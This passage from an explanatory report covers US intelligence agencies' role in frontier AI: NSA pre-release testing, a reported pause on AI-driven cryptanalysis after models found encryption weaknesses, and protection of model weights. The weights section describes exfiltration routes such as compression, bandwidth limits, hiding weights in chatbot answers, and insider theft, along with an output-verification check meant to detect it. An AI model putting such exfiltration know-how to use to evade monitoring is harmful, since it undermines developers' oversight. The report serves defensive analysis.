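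Supporters of the NSA's role have two good replies, the first of which is that the agency has the necessary skill. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the technical ability and staff to attack top models in tests and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The NSA breaks into well-defended networks as part of its job, so it can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target and whether an expert would find it impressive.

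The second reply is that the NSA has secret knowledge. It sees foreign hackers' tools and plans, so it can estimate how much a model would add to what hostile states can already do. Some test tasks may also depend on flaws that the public does not know about. Publishing those tasks would reveal the flaws, and developers could train future models on the tasks, which would make the scores meaningless.

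The NSA's skill is a strong reason to involve it in testing, but it is not the only body that can test models. CAISI had tested dozens of models before the order, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body, publishes results from its own hacking tests. Companies also worry that models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, which Uren notes is outside the NSA's expertise. Uren therefore wants the intelligence agencies to take part in testing without controlling all of it.

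Secret knowledge justifies hiding the test tasks, but not everything else the government has kept from the public. The government could publish the framework, describe the threshold in general terms and tell each developer its own score without revealing any unknown flaws. It could also let a few developer employees with security clearances inspect disputed tasks, or ask CAISI to repeat part of the test independently. Having the two agencies work together, as Budd has requested, would be a step toward such checks.

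### The Super Intelligence Force and the rejected models

In October the intelligence side gained more influence than it had sought in May, when the proposal was for an evaluation center in the office of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton would also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

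According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), by mid-October the task force was concentrating on ways to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. This approach requires no new statute, but it makes the legal basis of each restriction more important, because existing laws on matters such as exports give the government strong powers over some releases and none over others. The NSA also adopted the president's vocabulary, renaming its AI Security Center the *Super Intelligence Security Center*.

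VandeHei's report of December 6 suggests that the government's control over releases had gone well beyond the published rules. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and compares this to a "secret regulatory regime". He also reports rejections, which he attributes to the administration, but the NSA may or may not have made those decisions. He does not name the models or give dates.

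If the report is accurate, what it describes conflicts with the spirit of Trump's promise not to create a licensing system, but not necessarily with the wording. The promise limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved the powers agencies already had by law, and the Commerce Department relied on one of them in June. A request is also not a "mandatory" requirement, even if a company accepts it because it fears the consequences of refusing.

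The public may already know about some or all of the "several models". Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fit the description "pulled back", and GPT-5.6 might too. "Rejected" may instead refer to a model that a developer offered for testing and then never released, or released only after weakening it, but no public document shows that this happened. It is also unclear whether any of the models went through the voluntary program, and whether the developers were given reasons by the government or could appeal.

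VandeHei says it is not entirely clear why the administration keeps its heavier regulation quiet. It may want to keep the models' performance secret. It may also have political reasons, since Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. Developers may not want publicity either, because a rejection could worry investors, and criminals would learn from it which company has a model worth stealing.

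## What did the NSA do when AI found weaknesses in encryption?

In 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the government, and the NSA then reportedly asked them to pause this research. On December 2, the NSA urged the owners of classified systems to replace their encryption faster. Official documents confirm the discoveries and the warning. The evidence for the pause, and for the stricter rules the NSA is considering, comes mostly from anonymous sources.

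### The discoveries and the pause

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the remedy is to replace the algorithms rather than fix a bug in a program. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates, and it is unclear whether they found the same weaknesses.

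VandeHei writes that the private talks began in the summer and also involved Google, to a lesser extent. He says the companies told the NSA and CAISI that they had not cracked encryption, but plausibly could if they used enough computing power. That sounds milder than the joint statement, but both could be accurate if the models found a shortcut that still leaves an attacker with a great deal of work.

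*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) is a fuller copy of the Reuters report that all three companies had paused, and gives dates for two of them. The New York Times had already reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). In that account, the NSA also asked both companies to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

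| Company | Reported pause | Who reported it | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Holding pattern" since October | New York Times; Reuters, with the date from one source | No reply to Reuters |
| OpenAI | Recent, as of November 30 | The Information, New York Times, Reuters | Referred Reuters to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause |
| Google | Near standstill since November | Reuters | No reply to Reuters |

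VandeHei's doubt about whether every company complied may partly depend on the definition of a pause, since accounts could differ on whether a company had paused if a small team there still worked alongside the NSA. Several news organizations reported much the same thing, so some kind of pause very likely took place. If Anthropic's pause began in October, the NSA restrained the research for at least a month before it warned the public.

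### The warning

The NSA released three texts on December 2: an advisory on how to replace older encryption faster, a press release about the advisory for the owners of national security systems, and a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office. In the press release, the NSA described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the joint statement, it said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. That wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or one that is widespread but further in the future.

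VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had expected. All three endorsed it the same day, along with five other technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but said it posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

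Many people confused the secret findings with research that Anthropic had published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind the newer encryption that the NSA wants everyone to adopt. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) linked the research to the warning. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) were less sure, because the NSA had mentioned several companies and had not changed its advice on lattices. Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed that the two sets of findings were unrelated.

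NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, published only a short statement late on December 3, and it named no algorithms either. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and everyone else has to rely on fragments. One came from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Prince then backed off and advised them to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

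### RSA and elliptic curves

Most encrypted connections start with public-key cryptography. Its security depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo.

In RSA encryption, a website picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product. If the primes are 3 and 11, the website publishes 33, along with an exponent, which could be 3. To encrypt the message 4, a sender raises it to the power of 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The website decrypts this by raising 31 to a secret power, 7, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the 7. Real RSA products often have 617 digits, and no published method can split a properly chosen one on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

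Elliptic curve cryptography multiplies points the same way Dual_EC_DRBG does. A website multiplies a public point by a secret whole number and publishes the result. The best published attack on a well-chosen 256-bit curve needs about 2^128 steps to recover the secret number. Curves of this size include P-256, a NIST standard that much of the internet uses, and the curve that protects Bitcoin.

The best guess is that the AI companies found a weakness in these curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, considers 256-bit curves "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", in a passage that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. He infers that the attack works on ordinary computers, since a new quantum method would not be a serious threat without much better quantum computers. He also looked at the NSA's advisory, in which the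 agency told operators to remove several common methods but suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. By the usual estimates, RSA of that size is about as strong as P-256, so the NSA's preference for it suggests that P-256 is weaker than believed.

That inference is weaker if the NSA was only repeating old policy, which it may have been. Matishak and Martin note that the methods it told operators to remove already lacked approval for national security systems. The agency had dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015, when it also moved to larger keys for other algorithms.

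There is also more direct, though secondhand, evidence. Soghoian says the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Faisal says RSA with 2,048-bit keys was not broken.

Cryptographers call a system "broken" when an attack on it is clearly faster than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry out the attack. *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), written before the warning, stresses the difference between a publishable result and one that exposes real traffic. The table illustrates this difference for a 256-bit curve and a hypothetical machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

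| Steps needed | Time | Would cryptographers call the curve broken? |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128, the best published attack | 11 trillion years | No |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years | Yes |
| 2^80 | 14 days | Yes |

Only the last attack would let anyone read traffic. Nobody has said publicly how many steps the new attack needs.

### Why old messages are at risk

Someone who records an encrypted connection also records the public values exchanged at its start. If they can later work out the secret numbers behind those values, they may be able to read the whole recording. Recording traffic for this purpose is called "harvest now, decrypt later", and AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* notes a widespread belief that intelligence agencies already do it. The NSA says adversaries do. New encryption protects only what people send after they adopt it, so adopting it now would not protect an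 American diplomatic message that a foreign agency copied in 2020.

Digital signatures prove who wrote a message or program. An attacker gains little by forging one after everyone has stopped trusting the old signing method. But the NSA warns that some devices check their built-in software with algorithms that are difficult or impossible to update, so their owners may have to replace the hardware.

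Post-quantum cryptography is encryption built on mathematical problems that experts do not expect quantum computers to solve. Its main standards, which NIST published in 2024, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them is similar to solving a long list of equations after someone has added a small random error to each answer. A computer could easily find the unknown numbers if there were no errors, but the usual method makes the errors grow at every step until it fails, and researchers know of no efficient alternative. An attack on RSA or elliptic curves would not normally help break lattice-based encryption.

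Post-quantum cryptography relies on newer mathematics that has had less testing, which is why the NSA's urgency surprised Schneier (*NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Anthropic said its published research had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind that NIST's main standards use. Goldwasser points out that the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026), and NIST remains confident in the standards. Many browsers reduce the risk by combining an elliptic curve with a lattice method, so an attacker has to break both.

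The government was already hurrying to adopt post-quantum encryption before the warning. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on the change, and *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) set out how agencies should carry it out. Matishak and Martin say agencies have until 2035 to finish, with the most important systems due in 2030 and 2031, but Otto says the order moved the final deadline to 2030. New purchases for national security systems must meet the post-quantum rules from January 1, 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027.

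### The rules the NSA is considering

Reuters's sources described three proposals that the NSA had shared with AI companies:

- **Clearances.** People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- **Limits on users.** Companies would restrict what their commercial customers could do to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- **First look.** The NSA would see any significant finding in AI-powered code-breaking before anyone outside the laboratory did.

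One source said that under the first proposal, the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. The companies would have to ask for exemptions for their foreign experts or give the work to Americans.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already started on the second, adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But an engineer checking a bank's encryption may ask the same questions as a thief. If the model refuses both, the engineer loses a useful test and the thief may turn to a foreign model.

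The vaguest proposal is to give the NSA a first look at significant findings. The public does not know who would decide which findings were significant, how long the NSA could keep one to itself, or whether it could stop the company from publishing. Without a deadline, the NSA could easily use its early access to suppress a finding.

### What legal basis could the rules have?

The NSA needs no new law as long as the companies agree, and the government can use its contracts to encourage them. Compelling a company that refuses would be harder. The voluntary system for testing models before release does not help, because Trump's order on that system disclaims any power to require licenses for new models and does not cover research findings.

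The executive order that has governed classification since 2009 allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. A proof that a company's researchers found with its own model does not obviously qualify. The NSA could classify its own analysis of the proof, and it could probably make later work classifiable by funding it. Congress made an exception for nuclear secrets, but Bobby Inman failed to get a similar law for cryptography around 1980.

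Export controls look more promising for the government. The Commerce Department already restricts exports of technology for defeating encryption, and it can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company might then need a license to show a French employee an unpublished attack, which would have much the same effect as a clearance rule. But the Commerce Department, not the NSA, would have to impose this requirement, and the controls generally do not apply to published research.

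To get the first look at a discovery, the government might try the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February. President Biden used the act in 2023 to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Requiring developers to report a discovery would stretch the act further, though perhaps not by much.

A ban on publishing would raise the same free speech problem that the government faced when it tried to control cryptography in the past. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects a company that only wants to run a model on a mathematical problem. The government could probably keep some foreign researchers out and might be able to demand reports, but it would struggle to justify a general ban on the research.

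### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies, including the Commerce, Treasury and State Departments, the CIA and the NSA. The NSA also acts as the board's secretary. The White House published the current charter for the process in 2017.

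The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage the flaw could do and what intelligence it could provide. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the manufacturer within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. The first public figures showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years, but did not include the number it kept secret.

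Soghoian thinks the process is tilted toward secrecy and probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The charter partly supports that view, because it was written mainly for flaws in products, where the government can tell one manufacturer and wait for a fix. P-256 has no single manufacturer, and replacing it will take years. But the charter also requires an agency that finds a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function to report it to the NSA, which must then submit it to the process. A mathematical weakness could fall under that rule, although the NSA might answer that it no longer approves P-256.

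The process does not bind a private company, which can ordinarily publish its own discovery without asking the board. Once the company tells the NSA about a flaw, the government could put the flaw through the process. But the charter also allows agreements with outside partners to restrict disclosure. If the NSA first learned of the flaw under a confidential agreement, it might be able to argue that the board had nothing to decide.

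The charter also allows options between silence and full disclosure. The government can advise people on how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or tell allies about it in secret. The NSA did something very similar in December, when it urged a change of encryption without naming an attack, and also briefed the British. No public document shows whether the board made that choice or was asked to.

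### Would an agency with a first look warn or exploit?

The NSA has strong reasons to warn people about weaknesses in encryption. Americans rely on the same encryption as everyone else, and the agency cannot protect them quietly, because thousands of companies have to make the fixes and need to know why they are urgent. Secret attacks can also leak, as the NSA's EternalBlue hacking tool did.

The NSA also has strong reasons to exploit a finding. Foreign governments rely on the same standards, and the NSA has presumably been recording their traffic for years. A spy usually loses the use of a software flaw once the target fixes it, but a mathematical weakness keeps some of its value because old recordings stay readable even after everyone has switched to new encryption. The NSA could therefore warn everyone and still read what it had stored, but it would lose access to future traffic, which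 gives it a reason to delay.

To its credit, the NSA warned everyone in December, including the countries it spies on. But the public cannot tell what the agency did with the findings in the weeks before the warning, and there is no sign that it paused its own code-breaking when it asked the companies to pause theirs.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses all along. If it had, an earlier warning could have given everyone time to plan the change instead of rushing it, which may cause outages. The NSA's decision to drop P-256 in 2015 is consistent with earlier knowledge, but also with an ordinary preference for larger keys. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is some evidence that the NSA hadn't known, although a British official would be very unlikely to reveal an American secret.

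### The case for and against restraint

In his podcast interview on December 6, Sam Altman justified letting the government decide by calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". He did not confirm that the NSA had asked OpenAI to pause.

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. This is a serious worry because an attack on encryption may be much easier to steal than a model. A frontier model's weights are an enormous file, but a mathematical method might fit in an email or one employee's memory. There is less to steal if the companies stop before they have a practical attack.

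Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts part of this argument. She thinks companies should coordinate with national security agencies and hold back discoveries that threaten systems in use while others prepare a response. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. People come to trust encryption when it survives attacks, and she doubts that anyone can keep mathematics within national borders or a few laboratories. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as Fortune disclosed alongside her article.

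Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument with approval in their joint statement. OpenAI has thus backed both the government's authority over the research and a warning against slowing it. Industry leaders and independent experts have gone further, arguing that research controls would hurt national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

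Much depends on how soon someone else would make the same discoveries. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. Two American companies found weaknesses separately within a short time, which also suggests that others could. A Chinese laboratory might need longer than 90 days, since a model that does well on general tests is not necessarily as good at cryptography. Even so, changing encryption takes years, so a lead of a few months could only give the most important systems a head start.

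The strongest reason to continue the research is that the world will soon depend on lattice-based cryptography. If an AI model can find a serious weakness in it, it would be far better to know before banks and governments finish moving their systems. A pause on all AI-powered cryptography would stop the search for such weaknesses as well as the attacks on older methods.

A narrower arrangement could meet the officials' main concern. Companies could continue the research on isolated computers with a small staff and report serious findings to the NSA, NIST and CISA at the same time. The government would then have a fixed period to prepare a warning. To keep a finding secret after that, it would need approval from someone outside the intelligence agencies. The NSA would still learn of serious findings early, but it would no longer be the only agency deciding what to do with them.

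## Can model weights be protected from foreign intelligence agencies?

AI companies can probably protect their model weights from most criminals, but not yet from a leading intelligence agency that makes stealing them a priority. RAND, a US research organization, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that protection against such an operation was "currently not possible". It expected developers to need help from the national security agencies, though those agencies have lost some of their own most valuable secrets.

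### Why a thief would want the weights

Training a frontier model takes skilled staff and enormous amounts of data and computing. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A thief who copies the finished weights skips all of this and needs only enough computers to run the model and a description of its structure, which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent for about every 750 words.

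A foreign agency could use a stolen model to hack American networks. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND counts one leak of a leading model, Meta's Llama in 2023, and arguably a second, a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases the weights seem to have come from someone who had permission to use them. The lack of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public.

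### How long a theft takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second takes about 44 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 185 days.

| Outgoing speed | Full 2 terabytes | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds |
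| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 12 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 5 years | 116 days |

An intruder has to stay unnoticed for the whole transfer. A 44-hour transfer could fit into a weekend, but one that takes 185 days gives the developer much longer to spot it, and the model may be out of date before the transfer finishes. RAND therefore recommends that developers limit outgoing data. It recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, because an intruder who has taken over the software could switch off a software limit.

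The last column of the table shows one weakness of this defense, which is that a thief can compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports compressing weights by well over 16 times with little loss. A thief can compress them further than usual because the file can be unpacked later, while ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs efficiently. A developer would have to base its limit on the compressed size.

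A second weakness is that serving customers requires sending data out of the building. One megabit a second carries about 20,000 English words each second, which is plenty for a research team. But a chatbot that writes 1,000 words a day for each of 500 million users sends out about 3 terabytes of text daily, more than the size of the weights. An intruder who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would really have given those answers, with the aim of making a hidden theft take days or years rather than minutes or hours.

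RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Both groups may be right about different systems, since a strict limit is much more suitable for a model used only by the company's own researchers than for a popular chatbot. Network limits also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a 2-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket.

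### RAND's scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the developer's software, perhaps one that nobody else knows about, or steal an employee's password. An agency can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. It can tamper with a supplier's code or equipment before the developer installs it. It can break into a building and plant a device, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

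Strong defenses against one route do nothing about the others. A company with perfect software could still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs (OC1) to the strongest states' top-priority operations (OC5). Each of its five security levels is designed to stop the class with the same number and includes all the measures from the levels below.

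| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Commercial cloud security, login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
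| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for compartmented Top Secret material, eight layers |

Whether a model needs SL4 or SL5 protection depends on how much a state wants it, as well as on how capable the state is. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give only a handful the highest priority. A company could therefore need SL5 protection only because its next model is much better than everyone else's.

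RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, so reaching it would not guarantee safety. RAND's experts disagreed about whether that standard was realistic. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought nothing would seriously slow the strongest attackers. The experts agreed much more about the lower levels, where there is more public evidence.

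### Where the developers stand

Developers have published more about what they intend to do than about how secure they are. Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, but it roughly corresponds to SL3 on RAND's scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard as covering criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover a state that invents a new attack specifically for Anthropic, although the company expects to need protection against state-level theft later. Some other developers have made no public commitments about security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

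On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the phrase "highly vulnerable" to the newspaper and a warning about "catastrophic misuse" to the reviews.

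The rating is believable because it is close to what Anthropic had promised. A company below SL3 would be more worrying, since even a criminal group or an unhappy employee might be able to steal its weights.

An incident in July 2026 also suggests that the companies need better security. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that Hacktron, a security startup, took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts. The Tom's Hardware story that Harjas cites adds that the startup used Claude tools, reached OpenAI's internal code and proposed a harmless change as proof. The weights may be much better protected than the code, but a foreign agency would have more people and more time than a startup.

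### Building for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make the highest security level, SL5, achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard it published in March 2026, assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people who spend years and up to $1 billion on it. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, as did Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

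The design puts the developer's most important work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which run only software that the developer has tested and digitally signed. Each enclave is in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers have to go on an encrypted drive. The rooms are shielded against eavesdropping on the equipment's electronic signals, and nobody goes in alone.

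This would be a difficult way to run an AI company. Developers may want to train one model in several data centers, which constantly exchange huge amounts of data. This might be impossible if the data had to travel on drives. The hardware isn't ready either. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, part of the protection depends on the computer around the chip, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them now.

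Thiergart and colleagues think the most likely user is a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That would make isolation more affordable, although the company would still need other, less secure systems for the models it sells access to.

The research ideas behind a model are harder to protect than its weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a colleague can pass on a training trick in a short conversation, and a visitor can read one from a screen. Limits on outgoing data will not stop either. A foreign state that learned the method would still have to train its own model, but it could avoid many expensive mistakes.

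### Distillation is not weight theft

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, does not require breaking into the developer's systems. Anyone with an account can collect answers, though this may violate the company's terms of use. Distillation produces only an imitation, whereas stolen weights are the exact model. A distiller also has to pay for training and normally cannot copy a model that its developer has not released.

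In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the companies collected billions of tokens (words or parts of words) through millions of requests, that this began by late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through a gray market of resellers called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from.

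The agencies published few details that outsiders can check. They say the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those models came out in August and September 2025. This could be a mistake about dates and does not disprove the main accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the specifics, including the claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy.

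Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation. Ten billion tokens are about 40 gigabytes, one fiftieth of the 2-terabyte model in the example above, and the developer sends them out in its normal business. The agencies instead advise developers to look for unusual accounts, share information with each other and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. Changing answers could hurt customers who are wrongly suspected. Doctors at a hospital, for example, might get worse answers without knowing it.

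### What the agencies can add

Intelligence agencies have information that companies cannot get themselves. If the NSA is reading a foreign hacking group's messages, it may learn which developer the group plans to attack and how. It can also have its own hackers test a company's defenses. The NSA's September advisory was a public warning, and the agency can presumably give individual companies more detail in private.

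Agencies could also help with vetting. A private employer can check references and public records, but it usually cannot find out whether an applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of screening, which they call the best private approximation of the government's clearance system, but they leave open whether that would be enough for SL5.

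In NSPM-11, President Trump gave the agencies from June until early October 2026 to develop their security partnerships with "willing" AI companies, according to the text the White House released. The order went to the Director of National Intelligence, the secretaries of defense and energy, and the director of the NSA, acting through its AI Security Center. Besides help with vetting, threat intelligence and mock attacks, the partnerships may include security research that companies cannot do alone and the kind of technical support that weapons makers already get. Trump also mentioned protection from malicious distillation, two months after the White House accused China of it, as GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes.

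Trump also ordered a joint strategy for AI security within the national security agencies, and a plan for secure government computing centers. But he did not require AI companies to reach any particular security level. A company can refuse the help and keep its weights at SL2.

Including data centers is sensible because they face military attack as well as espionage. Iranian drone strikes knocked out power to Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates earlier in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

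### The agencies' own losses

An agency that offers to guard model weights should be able to guard its own secrets. US intelligence agencies have had several serious security failures since 2013, and insiders caused at least two of the most famous ones.

Edward Snowden was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he copied the NSA files he gave to journalists in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million documents. After the leak, the NSA began requiring two people for some sensitive system work. But in 2016 the FBI arrested another contractor, Harold Martin, who had been taking NSA material home for about 20 years. Investigators seized around 50 terabytes of data, equivalent to 25 copies of the example model.

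In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The NSA had reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. After learning of the theft, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix a month before the leak, but many organizations did not install it in time.

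North Korean hackers used EternalBlue that May in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND, and British hospitals had to cancel around 19,000 appointments. In June the Russian military used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world. RAND gives an estimated cost of more than $10 billion. The NSA's tool caused only part of this damage, because NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords.

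The CIA's worst known loss of this kind was Vault 7, a collection of its hacking tools and documents that WikiLeaks began to publish in March 2017. A CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, had stolen the material a year earlier. The CIA's internal investigators found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. They could not tell how much Schulte had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They admitted that if he had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

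The Vault 7 case is the closest to weight theft, because the stolen material was large, digital and useful to anyone who had it. Stolen weights could be even harder to deal with, because a developer cannot patch a copy of its model in another country the way Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue used.

Another breach came to light in November 2026, when hackers were reported to have entered a system that the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies used to analyze public information, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a copy of a New York Times report. The Associated Press' *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026) also reported the CIA breach. The hackers apparently used Artex, an AI hacking tool released by a Chinese engineer. Some early signs pointed to China,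 but investigators did not know who was responsible. The New York Times's sources said no classified material was at risk, so the breach is little evidence of how the agencies would protect a model. The NSA's classified network also failed for several days that month, though officials said an attack was not the cause.

These failures do not show that AI companies would do better. The agencies employ tens of thousands of people and have kept many secrets for decades, and the public mostly hears about the ones that leak. But Snowden, Martin and Schulte had passed the government's background checks. Agency vetting could help an AI company, but the company would still need controls that protect against theft by trusted employees.

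### Letting an agency inside

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. This is reasonable, because a developer would bear only part of the harm if a foreign state stole its model and used it to attack hospitals, so it has too little reason to pay for SL5. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China also has many ways to get American technology besides hacking. A company has little chance of watching all of them.

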